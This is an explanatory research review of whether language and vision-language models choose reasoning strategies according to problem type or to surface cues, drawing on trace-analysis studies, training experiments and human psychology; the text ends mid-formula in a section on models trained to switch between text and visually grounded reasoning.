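# Testing whether language and vision-language models choose a reasoning strategy to fit the problem or repeat trained patterns

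## The question and why varied reasoning does not answer it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Given a hard problem, a current model usually writes out its working, which researchers call the *trace*, before it gives an answer. On one problem the trace calculates forwards from the given quantities, on another it works backwards from the result, and on a third it lists the possible cases and rejects them one by one. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, write similar traces about diagrams and charts.

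A *strategy* is a way of solving a problem, such as working backwards or trying every case. It shows in the *reasoning structure* of the trace, meaning the kinds of steps and their order. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning structure changed with the kind of problem in traces from 18 models. It is harder to say why. A model may recognize what the problem requires, or it may reproduce whatever pattern went with similar wording in its training. Both lead to nearly the same reasoning on familiar problems, but on unfamiliar ones a model that reproduces patterns can apply the wrong method fluently and at length.

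### Where the strategies come from

Training happens in stages. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, points out that the resulting model is a predictor, not yet an assistant, and may well follow a quiz question with another quiz question because quiz questions usually come in lists.

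*Supervised fine-tuning* then shows the model example solutions to imitate. For reasoning, each example consists of a problem, a trace and a final answer (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*). In the notation of *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), training adjusts the model π to maximise the sum of log π(y | x) over the examples, where x is the problem and y is the whole written solution. This sum is high when the model gives high probability to the solutions in the data.

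Reinforcement learning does not use example solutions. The model makes its own attempts, a program checks the final answer, and training raises the expected reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The procedure therefore reinforces any reasoning trace that yields a correct answer, as *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

Neither objective contains a term for why a model chooses a strategy. Yu and colleagues nonetheless write that imitating long traces "compels the model to internalize intrinsic causal structures" instead of exploiting surface correlations. They hope for this outcome, but it does not follow from the formula. If a phrase predicts the strategy in the training data, a model can reach a high score by relying on that phrase.

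Much therefore depends on how test problems relate to training problems. *In-distribution* problems come from the same range as the training data, though the model need not have seen any of them before. *Out-of-distribution* problems differ from that range in some stated way, and the change from one to the other is a *distribution shift*. The difference has to be stated because "different from training" means little on its own. For example, Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, give a model a function and an output string, and the model has to find inputs that produce that output. Training uses outputs of 4 to 6 digits and requires two solutions. New functions with the same lengths and number of solutions count as in-distribution. The shifted tests use outputs of 6 to 10 digits, require 3 to 6 solutions, do both, or use functions that change the length of the string.

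### Two hypotheses and the cases between them

The *problem type* is the set of features that determine which strategies work. A *surface cue* is a feature, such as wording, format or image style, that often accompanies a problem type but does not affect which strategies work.

Two invented problems show the difference. "Someone doubles a number, adds 3 and gets 11. What was the original number?" is naturally solved by working backwards, subtracting 3 and then halving. "The original number is 4. Someone doubles it and adds 3. What is the result?" needs only a forward calculation. Both contain the phrase "original number". If that phrase almost always appeared in training with problems solved by working backwards, a model could learn to work backwards either when the starting value is unknown or when the phrase appears.

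Write t for the type of a problem x, c for its surface cue, and P(s | x) for the *selection policy*, the probability that the model adopts strategy s on x. The hypotheses are then:

- Selection depends on type: P(s | t, c) = P(s | t). Once the type is fixed, changing the cue makes no difference.
- Selection depends on the cue: P(s | t, c) = P(s | c). Once the cue is fixed, changing the type makes no difference, even when the strategy no longer works.

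When t and c nearly always occur together, the two equations predict nearly the same behaviour, including traces that vary from one kind of problem to the next. Varied traces are therefore no evidence for one hypothesis over the other, even when they seem to suit the problem.

People who favour the cue hypothesis often say that the model has memorised patterns. A *memorised pattern* here is a strategy or solution that the model uses because the problem resembles training examples, whether or not it fits. It need not be a word-for-word copy.

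Many possible models satisfy neither equation. One might follow a rule about problem type that holds only over a limited range. Pang and Wang's model derived its answers step by step on problems like those in training, but guessed whole strings much more often on harder ones. "Memorised" doesn't describe this well, because the model had never seen the test functions, but a model that understood what such problems require would have kept using the method on the harder ones, where it was most needed. Another model might use the same strategy on every problem, so that P(s | t, c) = P(s). It would get full marks for selection on a test made up entirely of problems that suit that strategy. A third might respond to both type and cue, with the cue deciding the strategy when the type is hard to identify.

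Other evidence suggests that the same model can both recall answers and compute them afresh. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models given problems with altered numbers still gave the original answer in around 30% of cases when they had to answer without writing a new reasoning trace. The share dropped when they could reason afresh, to below 20% in most languages for the 32-billion-parameter model. *Reason to Rote* (2025) compares the circuits (connected parts of the network that carry out a computation) behind memorised noisy examples with those behind ordinary generalisation. The generalisation circuits appeared to be subsets of the memorisation circuits, which suggests that the models built memorisation on top of the mechanisms they use to generalise.

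For these reasons, "genuine" and "memorised" are better treated as ends of a spectrum than as two categories. An experiment can measure how much the model's choice of strategy changes with the problem type when the cue is fixed, how much it changes with the cue when the type is fixed, and across what range of problems each result holds.

### Selection, execution and the accuracy figure

Picking a strategy is one achievement and carrying it out is another. *Selection* is which strategy the model adopts on a given problem. *Execution* is how accurately the model carries out the strategy it has adopted. The chance of a correct answer combines them:

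P(correct | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) × P(correct | s, x)

The sum runs over the available strategies. The first factor is the selection policy and the second is the success rate of strategy s on this problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, write the same sum for models that choose between tools, such as a web search and a Python interpreter. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Strategies*, focus on the second factor, which they call strategy utility. Strategy utility depends on both the strategy and the model using it, since a plan that works well for one model may be too hard for another. To estimate it, they had a small model draft eight strategies for each problem and try each one 24 times.

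An accuracy score doesn't separate errors in choosing a strategy from errors in executing it. Suppose one model always chooses the right strategy but executes it correctly only 60% of the time. Another chooses the right strategy 60% of the time, executes it without error, and fails whenever it chooses wrongly. Both score 60%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar result in experiments, where models all scored about 80% for different reasons. A single answer is no more informative because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a sound strategy can fail through a slip in execution and a fragile one can succeed through a lucky correction.

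*Spurious Tool Use* shows that accuracy can hide a large change in how a model uses tools. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which do not. They attached a tag to every factual question that looked like a label from a web index but carried no information about whether a search would help. They then added the tag to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model searched the web on 0.9% of these problems without the tag and on 40.1% with it. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, because the model could run an unnecessary search, ignore the results and still solve the problem.

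The hidden effect did not always appear, though. Tags suggesting programming were attached to the mathematics problems in training, but they led to few extra Python calls on factual questions. Yang and colleagues connect this with the model's limited improvement at mathematics during training, because in their experiments the model came to depend on a cue only where it had learned to use the tool well. If that holds more widely, competence on familiar problems does not protect a model from depending on cues.

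To separate the two factors, an experimenter has to fix the strategy or observe it. Psychologists who study arithmetic have a standard way to fix it, the choice/no-choice method, which Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues (2018) describe in *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*. In one condition, people use whichever of two or three strategies they prefer. In the others, they must solve every problem with one prescribed strategy, which measures execution separately from choice. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that write proofs. If the prompt already supplies a working strategy, success depends on execution alone. The probability of unaided success is then the sum, over all points in the trace, of the chance of finding a strategy at that point multiplied by the chance of completing the proof in the space that remains.

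Researchers usually identify the strategy by classifying the trace. Some use fixed rules, and many use an *LLM judge*, a second language model that labels or grades the first model's output. Others look for the strategy inside the network with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as the strategy the model is about to use, from the model's internal activity.

### An invented example

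Suppose there are two equally common types of problem, each with exactly one strategy that works and a usual surface cue. In a set of 100 familiar problems, the cue matches the type in 95. A solver that chooses by type selects the right strategy for all 100, and a solver that chooses by the cue selects it for 95. This gap would widen if the cues were reversed, so that every problem carried the cue of the other type, or if they were assigned at random.

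| How the solver selects | Cue matches type in 95 of 100 | Cues reversed | Cues independent of type |
|---|---|---|---|
| By type | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| By cue | 95 | 0 | about 50 |
| Same strategy every time | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The type-reader and the cue-reader switch strategies about equally often on the familiar set. They choose different strategies on only five of the 100 problems, and a difference in how accurately they execute those strategies can hide that gap. Suppose the type-reader executes its strategy correctly 90% of the time, the cue-reader does so 95% of the time, and the wrong strategy always fails. The type-reader then gets 90 answers right, and the cue-reader also gets about 90 (95 × 0.95 = 90.25). Even if the difference in execution didn't offset the gap, a score near 90 on 100 problems has a sampling error of about three points. When the cues are reversed, the type-reader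 still scores 90 and the cue-reader scores 0.

Real results are rarely this clear-cut, largely because the wrong strategy often gets some answers right. If it produced the right answer 60% of the time, the cue-reader would get about 60 of the 100 reversed problems right without once choosing the right strategy. That score could easily be mistaken for a partial grasp of the problem type.

In the last column, the cue-reader and the solver with one fixed habit both select correctly about half the time, but they fail on different problems. The cue-reader selects wrongly wherever cue and type disagree, while the solver with a fixed habit selects wrongly on every problem of one type. Telling them apart requires a *crossed test*, in which problem type and surface cue vary independently so that each cue appears with each type, with correct selections counted separately for each combination.

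### The same question about people

Psychologists studied whether people respond to the problem or to habit long before language models existed. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out a quantity of water with three unmarked jars. *Mind the Trap*, a later study that used the same task, lists typical problems. In one, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third twice. After several such problems comes one with jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18. The practised routine still works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18), but adding 15 and 3 is simpler. Luchins found that people who had practised the long routine tended to keep using it, while those who hadn't used the shorter method.

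He also included problems on which the routine fails. With jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6, the routine gives 9, but the solution is 14 − 8.

Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems. On the first two problems that allowed both methods, 79 students got both answers right, but only 24 used the short method on both. The share who did so was 76% with no practice, zero after ten practice problems and 7% after forty. Accuracy barely reflected this difference until the problem that the practised method could not solve, which 95% of the unpractised students got right, compared with 43% of those given forty practice problems. These results contradict Luchins's view that practice beyond the first problem made no difference.

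Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment on three language models of the time in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, but six problems per condition were too few to support a firm conclusion.

Luchins's subjects carried a habit from one problem to the next. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, studied what people first notice in a problem. They asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without working out the solutions. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but they grouped the problems differently. The undergraduates put problems about inclined planes together and problems about rotating discs together. The doctoral students grouped problems by the physical law that governs the solution,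 such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law.

A follow-up in the same report used 20 new problems that roughly crossed surface features with physical laws, so that the same objects appeared under different laws. One pair was identical except for the question at the end. A novice sorted entirely by surface features and put two problems under conservation of energy because their stories mentioned energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. A physics professor sorted by law with one exception. A fourth-year undergraduate fell in between, using the laws but splitting the force problems according to the objects in them. These results come from individual sorters and cannot show how common each pattern is, but the fourth-year student illustrates selection that depends on both type and cue.

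Experts also use a problem's wording to identify its type. When Chi and colleagues asked people to circle the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, experts and novices chose largely the same ones. But the experts inferred different things from those words, for instance that a problem described a situation before and after an event with no outside force at work. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre later found, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, that experts relied mostly on underlying principles when judging whether two problems had similar solutions, but that surface similarity still made their judgements worse.

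## What reasoning traces show across problem types

The simplest way to study strategy choice is to read what models write on many kinds of problem, label the steps and count them. In the November 2026 version of their study, Li and colleagues did this for 192,212 traces and added 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. The Decoder's article *New study maps how AI models think and where their reasoning breaks* covers an earlier version, with 171,485 traces and only 54 from people, and some of the findings it describes have since changed.

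### Turning a trace into a graph

Li and colleagues began with 28 *elements* of reasoning taken from research on human cognition. Four are properties of valid reasoning, such as logical coherence. Five are ways of controlling one's own thinking, including choosing a strategy and evaluating progress. Seven are ways of organising information, such as a sequence or a hierarchy. The other twelve are operations, including *forward chaining* (reasoning from known facts to the goal), *backward chaining* (reasoning from the goal to the facts), *verification* (checking a single step) and *selective attention* (focusing on the relevant details). Forward and backward chaining are themselves strategies, but most of the elements are smaller parts of a reasoning structure.

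Sixteen reasoning models with public weights each attempted 10,597 text problems. Another model, o4-mini, sorted the problems into categories devised by the education researcher David Jonassen. *Well-structured* problems, such as algorithmic exercises and school story problems, have a clear goal and a known way to reach it. *Ill-structured* problems, such as policy dilemmas, have vague or conflicting goals and no agreed solution. Diagnosis problems, which require finding a fault and proposing a remedy, fall between the two.

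GPT-4.1 then labelled the traces. For each element, it marked the stretches of text, or *spans*, that show the element and scored the whole trace 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). Long traces contain more of nearly every element, so Li and colleagues multiplied each score by log 368 / log w, where w is the length of the trace in words and 368 is the median length.

The spans form a graph of steps, in which each node is an element and each edge records how two spans are positioned relative to each other. NEXT means one span follows the other, CONTAINS means one lies mostly inside the other, and PARALLEL means both cover nearly the same text, for instance because their start and end points differ by no more than 20 characters in total.

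To compare many traces at once, Li and colleagues condensed their graphs into a summary of up to seven elements, which they call a *topology*. The *typical* topology starts with the element that most often comes first. From there it repeatedly follows the most frequent edge to an element it doesn't yet include. The *successful* topology follows the same procedure but ranks elements and edges by how closely they go with correct answers. The measure is normalised pointwise mutual information:

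NPMI(e) = log [P(e, correct) / (P(e) × P(correct))] / −log P(e, correct)

This score is zero when e and a correct answer occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they occur together more often. The successful topology starts with the highest-scoring element among those that begin correct traces, and it ends early if no remaining edge has a positive score.

The models may never have written a trace with either topology, because the procedure picks one step at a time from pooled data. The whole path may be rare even if each link in it is common.

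### What changes with the kind of problem

The 16 text models used the elements in similar proportions, and their frequency rankings were almost identical (ρ = 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Logical coherence, sequential organisation and forward chaining were near the top for every model. Part of this similarity may arise because at least nine of the 16 are either DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, or smaller models trained on its output.

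Reasoning structure changed between problem categories. The clearest comparison uses 30 problems that Li and colleagues wrote themselves, ten each of story problems, diagnosis problems and case analyses. The problems needed no specialist knowledge, and both people and models attempted them. The table shows how much selected scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, differed between story problems and case analyses, which are ill-structured.

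| Element | Change in people | Change in models |
|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | −0.72 | −0.64 |
| Sequential organisation | −0.49 | −0.41 |
| Network organisation | +0.66 | +0.78 |
| Strategy selection | +0.52 | +0.67 |
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Evaluation of progress | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Verification of steps | −0.16 | −0.76 |

In the first four rows, models and people adjusted in the same direction and by similar amounts. When there was no formula to apply, both relied less on step-by-step derivation and spent more effort relating ideas and choosing an approach. In the last three rows, models and people differed considerably. People checked their reasoning about as much on case analyses as on story problems, while models largely stopped checking theirs on case analyses.

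Li and colleagues suggest that models check their work where an answer can be recomputed, which is also where reinforcement learning can reward them. If so, the checking is partly a trained habit that comes with exercise-like problems. This is plausible, but the traces alone can't confirm it. A model that understood both problems might also check a policy recommendation less than a sum, because recomputing a sum is useful and a recommendation offers nothing as definite to recompute.

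After correction for length, 25 of the 28 elements appeared more often in model traces than in human ones across all 30 problems. The Decoder reported that in the earlier version, people used hierarchical organisation and backward reasoning far more than models did, but models score higher on both in the current data. The comparison is still difficult because people thinking aloud leave out familiar steps.

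People's reasoning traces scored 1.81 for logical coherence when the answer was correct and 1.02 when it was incorrect. For models, the gap was only 0.17. Models' incorrect traces were almost as coherent as their correct ones, so a coherent trace is poor evidence that the model chose a suitable strategy.

### How traces begin, and what guidance changes

Forward chaining was the most common first element in traces on both algorithmic problems (36%) and diagnosis problems (45%), but the successful topologies for both categories began with selective attention. Li and colleagues compare this with expert problem solvers, who identify the type of problem before they start on it.

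That comparison has limits. On the story problems in the smaller set, the successful topologies of both people and models began with forward chaining, so calculating right away sometimes works. The direction of causation is also unclear. A model may pick out the relevant details first because it has already found a likely way to solve the problem.

To test whether the order of steps matters, Li and colleagues gave models instructions based on the successful topologies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each category's topology into a written plan, from 344 words for story problems to 1,215 for dilemmas, which they placed before the problem. They tested 15 models on 50 problems in each of 11 categories. Each model had originally solved half of its problems and failed the other half, so the experiment could detect harm as well as improvement.

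With guidance, the five most accurate models gained 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems and 5.9 on well-structured ones. The middle five hardly changed on average (+1.0), and the weakest five lost 3.6 points. DeepScaleR-1.5B had the largest average loss, 13.1 points, probably because it is too small to follow a long plan while solving a problem. Guidance also lowered the strong models' scores on logic puzzles by 4.0 points.

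The strong models' gains suggest that they could carry out a reasoning structure they hadn't adopted by themselves, and that their weakness is in selecting a structure rather than executing it. Li and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. But the experiment gave the models the problem's category along with the plan, so it could not show whether they would have recognised the category unaided. It also didn't test an equally long plan written for the wrong category, so any detailed advice to slow down and be systematic might have produced some of the improvement.

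The biggest gain, 18.8 points on dilemmas, may partly reflect how the responses were graded. Dilemmas have no answer key, so GPT-4.1 compared each response with a reference answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the guidance. Claude's plan for dilemmas is to identify the affected parties, the hard constraints and any irreversible consequences. A response that follows this plan may score better because it is organised like the reference answer. The smaller gain on well-structured problems is more convincing because most of them have checkable answers.

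The study provides much less evidence about images. Its 18,000 image traces come from Zebra-CoT, a collection of worked solutions for training, which the study counts as one of its 18 models. Some solutions came from existing datasets, and others were templates that Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 refined. The traces show what a vision-language model might learn to imitate, not which strategy it selects when it sees a problem. Only nine of the image problems are ill-structured, too few for any comparison between categories.

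### Training format and subject matter

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, built their categories from the traces instead of using a fixed list, which can miss strategies that nobody thought to include. They took answers by three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models to mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, and had GPT-4o propose pairs of opposite ways of reasoning, such as "top-down" and "bottom-up". A clustering program reduced the resulting 4,057 pairs to six dimensions, and GPT-4o then placed each answer on one side of each dimension. Four human evaluators found 92–97% of the results reasonable, depending on the stage, compared with 51% for labels from an earlier fixed list.

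Lee and colleagues found that models tended to use similar strategies on similar questions, with question similarity explaining about 40% of the variation in strategy similarity (R² = 0.405). They measured similarity with a language model's numerical representation of the text, which mixes subject, wording and mathematical content. The correlation therefore can't distinguish a model that recognises problem types from one that reacts to familiar phrases, since both would produce it.

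Their training experiment gives more evidence about where strategies come from. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same 100,000 mathematics problems. One copy had to write its own answers, while the other got the problems in multiple-choice form, with four wrong options written by GPT-4o. To test the effect of subject, they kept the multiple-choice format and replaced the mathematics with science and common-sense questions.

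Lee and colleagues then compared the models' strategies on the same test questions using Cohen's d, a standardised measure of the difference between two groups, on which 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Changing the subject of the training data had effects below 0.2, while changing its format had effects of up to 1.5. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the model trained on multiple choice worked bottom-up in nearly 85% of its answers, compared with about 15% for the model trained on written answers. The multiple-choice model tended to consider several approaches early and answer briefly. The written-answer model followed one line of reasoning at length and kept checking it. On a set of open-ended requests, it wrote "wait" an average of 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 for the multiple-choice model.

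Answer options can legitimately change which strategies work, since a solver can eliminate them one by one, but both models were given the same test questions. The difference between them must therefore come from training, much as people in Luchins's experiments applied a practised routine to a new set of jars. This is good evidence for habit but weaker evidence for dependence on cues, because the models may have acquired different defaults that they apply to everything. Lee and colleagues would have had to present each test question to the same model in both formats to find out whether multiple-choice format triggers a strategy. The small effect of subject was also found only with multiple-choice training, and might be larger elsewhere.

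Like Li and colleagues, they tried to steer models towards better strategies. Telling the model to follow the strategies that had worked best on a dataset raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 72.7% to 79.1%. However, they gave these instructions only on questions the model had first answered wrongly, and counted its earlier correct answers as still correct. Accuracy therefore could not fall, and the result doesn't show how many correct answers the instructions might have made wrong.

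### When training gives no reason for a choice

Written solutions seldom explain why their author picked one method over another. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) call such a point a fork in the road, where several continuations are possible and the text so far doesn't contain enough information to learn which to take. They hypothesize that a model trained on many unexplained forks learns to choose between continuations using irrelevant cues.

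The first test used puzzles made of simple equations, such as m = n + 12 and k = m + 3. In each puzzle, two chains of equations start from the same variable, but only one leads to the target, the variable whose value must be found. Working forwards requires choosing a chain at the first step, and the training examples always started on the right one without explaining why. Working backwards from the target avoids this choice.

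Nguyen and colleagues trained two small models, with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, on 6,400 puzzles. They measured *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n sampled attempts succeed, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n attempts. Models trained on backward solutions soon scored almost perfectly for every k. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k for large k rose and then fell. These models had come to give one first step high probability whether or not it was right, so when it was wrong, further attempts mostly repeated the mistake.

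Adding one sentence to the start of each forward solution removed the problem. The sentence named the variables the target depends on and the chain to choose. After 16 passes through the data, the smaller model solved 93% of puzzles on a single attempt and nearly all of them within 32 attempts. The difficulty had come from the lack of a reason for the choice in the examples, not from the forward direction.

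Nguyen and colleagues also shuffled the order of a puzzle's equations. The order does not affect the solution, but changing it could change which chain the model chose. This is the study's most direct evidence that a surface cue in the question affects selection, although it comes from two very small models and a single step in an artificial puzzle.

A second experiment used ordinary school mathematics, with half the training solutions in prose and half in Python code. In one version of the data, each problem had a single solution, in either prose or code. In the other, each problem had a solution in each style. Models trained with both styles for each problem continued to mix them on new problems. Models trained with one solution per problem gradually split the test questions into two groups, answering one group almost always in code and the other almost always in prose.

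This result shows that a model can learn to vary its method consistently from problem to problem without being taught what each problem requires. Someone who read only the first version's answers would conclude that it consistently matched its method to the problem, but the training solutions included no explanation of why one problem called for code and another for prose. Nguyen and colleagues didn't establish which features of the questions drove the split, and some questions may have suited code better.

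Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in publicly released models, the *distilled* versions of DeepSeek-R1. These are smaller models trained to imitate solutions by larger ones, some direct and others with frequent backtracking and checking. The researchers forced the models to begin their traces with particular words and left the questions unchanged. Traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" contained backtracking and checking, and were longer and usually more accurate on mathematics. Traces that began with "To" were more likely to proceed directly to an answer. Across mathematics benchmarks, the choice of opening changed accuracy by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8.

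The models often opened their answers in ways that didn't suit the question. Asked for 66 + 50 in base 7, where digits run only from 0 to 6, an 8-billion-parameter model with no forced opening added the columns directly, lost track of a carried digit and answered 116. When forced to start with "Okay", it converted the numbers to base 10 as a check and reached the right answer, 146. On such questions, forcing a backtracking start improved performance by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, however, the models tended to deliberate when they should have answered directly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece when it started with "The", but deliberated and settled on Thessaloniki when it started with "Okay".

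Nguyen and colleagues conclude that strategy in these models depends on irrelevant words rather than the structure of the problem. The forced openings support only part of this conclusion. Because they are words in the trace rather than the question, they show how strongly an early choice affects the rest of the trace, but not why a model favors one opening over another. The poor fit between the default openings and the problems is better evidence that the models don't select a strategy by problem type. However, that evidence comes from small models of early 2025 and only two kinds of question, which differ in subject and wording as well as in how much checking they need.

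A related experiment suggests that training had suppressed alternative strategies without erasing them. Nguyen and colleagues trained the two small models on mathematics and then had each start its attempts from any of its eight most likely opening words. Late in training, this recovered much of the pass@k that the models had lost, and it usually worked better than making every word of the answer more random. The guidance experiment by Li and colleagues suggests the same, since a prompt drew out reasoning that models seldom produced without one.

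### Deliberation in text and image models

Reasoning models that take images need evidence from their own traces, and *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) provides it. The study covers 15,282 traces from eight text models and seven vision-language models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Some of the models were "thinking" models, trained to reason at length before answering, and the rest were mostly ordinary instruction-following models from the same families. Three of the six benchmarks used text and three used images, and both sets covered puzzles, mathematics and questions that need specialist knowledge. GPT-4o judged whether each trace showed any of nine behaviours.

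Thinking models differed sharply from the other models in three reasoning behaviors. They corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of traces, depending on the benchmark, compared with 3–15% for the other models. They also tested alternative hypotheses and expressed uncertainty much more often. These differences appeared on all six benchmarks, with both text and images, and trace length explained only part of them.

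To see whether these behaviours go with correct answers, Nyandwi and colleagues calculated what they call Behavioral Lift:

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Testing hypotheses had a Lift of only 1 percentage point. Expressing uncertainty had a Lift of −13.9 points in text models and −16.1 in vision-language models, while self-correction had a Lift of +12.4 points in text models and +20.1 in vision-language models. The behaviours with the highest Lift, such as matching expressed confidence to the strength of the reasoning, were hardly more common in thinking models than in the others.

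The figures for matched confidence are suspiciously large, at +79.6 points in text and +72.2 with images. GPT-4o saw the correct answer while it labelled the traces, which may have made it easier to call a model overconfident when its answer was wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that easy questions produce both calm reasoning and correct answers. They had the same models answer the same questions eight times each, and matched confidence still went with correct answers. But they note that a model may sound appropriately confident because it is already on the right track, and they present Lift as descriptive rather than causal.

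The more informative result about strategy choice is that the thinking models' extra deliberation appeared widely, including on LogiQA2, a test of reasoning about short arguments where it helps to recognise an argument's form quickly. The ordinary models took shortcuts in 34.2% of their LogiQA2 answers, against 20.3% for the thinking models, and scored higher, 58.4% to 54.1%. On the other text benchmarks the thinking models did better, partly because they recovered more often from their own mistakes. They seem to have brought to LogiQA2 a deliberate style that helps elsewhere, as one would expect if that style were a trained default. But how often each behaviour appeared varied a good deal between benchmarks, and none of the nine behaviours is a complete strategy, so the study can't show that the models ignored the type of problem.

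Vision-language models got 87.8% of answers right when their statements about the image were accurate, and 26.9% when they were not. Mentioning the image at all made almost no difference (−3.3 points). Thinking models neglected the image less often than the others (36.0% of traces against 47.4%) but more often described things that weren't there (24.7% against 18.0%). These errors make it harder to judge a model's choice of strategy from a visual trace. A model that misreads a diagram may choose a strategy that fits its misreading, and its wrong answer will then look like the result of a poor choice of strategy.

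### Why observation cannot rule out every cue

A single good example can show that a model uses a surface cue. If the model switches to another chain when the equations are reordered but the problem stays the same, the order must have influenced its choice. Showing that a model uses no such cues is much harder. In the notation of the two hypotheses, finding that P(s | t, c) = P(s | t) for one cue c rules out only that cue. A model unaffected by the order of the equations may still depend on the names of the variables, the length of the question or some feature nobody has thought of.

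Collections of existing problems also lack many combinations of problem type and cue. For example, the main source for the large corpus of Li and colleagues contained almost no dilemmas, so they added 290 claims about biomedicine and geopolitics, rewritten as questions. Most of the corpus's dilemmas come from these claims. If a model reasons differently on them, it may be responding to the conflict between values, the subject matter or the way the claims were rewritten. Statistical adjustment can't separate these explanations because the corpus has hardly any dilemmas about other subjects or in other wording.

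Some of Jonassen's problem categories are defined partly by a surface cue. A story problem, for example, is a calculation embedded in a narrative. Without the narrative, the same calculation would count as an algorithmic problem, although the same strategy solves both. If a model's reasoning structure changes between these two categories, the model could therefore be responding to the narrative alone.

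Li and colleagues note that current methods for getting models to choose strategies leave open whether the choice rests "on a problem's structure or on its surface". More traces from the same problems would make their averages more precise but would not add the missing combinations of structure and surface.

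## Models trained to choose how to reason, with text and with images

Several research groups have trained models to choose between ways of reasoning. The models have few options and their choices are easy to observe, so these studies can report how often a model picks each option on each kind of problem.

### How much a better choice could gain

The StyleBench benchmark compared five reasoning styles in 15 models and found that none was best in every case. This result does not show how much a model could gain by switching styles between questions.

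In a pilot study for *Group Pattern Selection Optimization*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted reasoning traces from seven models and found that about 98% followed one of three patterns: solving directly, solving and then checking, or exploring several solutions. Most models checked by default. The researchers then prompted two of the models to use each pattern on GPQA and on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Scores rose substantially when they selected the most accurate pattern for each question.

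This scoring method exaggerates the benefit because it picks the best-scoring pattern after seeing the results. Suppose three patterns are equally good on a question, each with a 50% chance of success. With four attempts per pattern, the best of the three will score about 71% on average, even though choosing between them gains nothing. The pilot therefore gives an upper limit on what a perfect chooser could achieve, and the true figure may be well below it.

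To train a model to choose a pattern, Wang and colleagues had it answer each mathematics problem eight times under each of four instructions, one for each of the three patterns and one called "adaptive". They trained it only on the answers from the most successful instruction, breaking ties in favor of the shortest answer. They hid the instruction during training so that the model would have to learn to adopt the pattern without being told. Average scores rose by 0.8 to 3.2 points in four models.

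It is unclear how much of this came from choosing. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.3 across AIME and GPQA with the full method and 43.1 without the step that picks the best pattern. But only the second version had a penalty for drifting from the original model. With the penalty in both, the scores were 43.9 and 43.1. On each year's AIME problems, that difference is one correct answer in 120.

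### Training a model to reason in words or with boxes

A model's choice of strategy is easier to see in vision-language models, because two of their strategies look quite different in a trace. In *text-based* reasoning, the model describes and calculates in words, while in *visually grounded* reasoning, it names objects and gives the coordinates of a box around each one. Models trained only on text-based reasoning tend to be good at mathematics but can lose accuracy at finding small objects, and models trained only on visually grounded reasoning tend to show the reverse.

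Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts*, trained models called AdaVaR to use both. Every response starts with a marker for the mode. For an image i and question q, the probability of a marker m, trace t and answer a is then:

P(m, t, a | i, q) = P(m | i, q) × P(t, a | m, i, q)

The first factor is selection and the second is execution. Experimenters can measure selection by counting the markers the model writes. They can measure execution in each mode by supplying the marker themselves, much as psychologists do with the choice/no-choice method.

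Training began with supervised fine-tuning on equal numbers of examples of both modes. The grounded examples lacked multiple-choice questions, so GPT-4o rewrote some of these examples in that format. Without this step, the model could have learned to reason in words whenever a question had answer options.

Fine-tuning taught the model both modes but not when to use them. The researchers then turned to reinforcement learning. For each question, the model made eight attempts, four starting with each marker, and a correct answer earned a reward of 1. If μᵥ and μₜ are the average rewards of the grounded and text attempts, and σᵥ² and σₜ² their variances, the grounded marker receives the score

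Aᵥ = Φ[(μᵥ − μₜ) / √(σᵥ² + σₜ²)]

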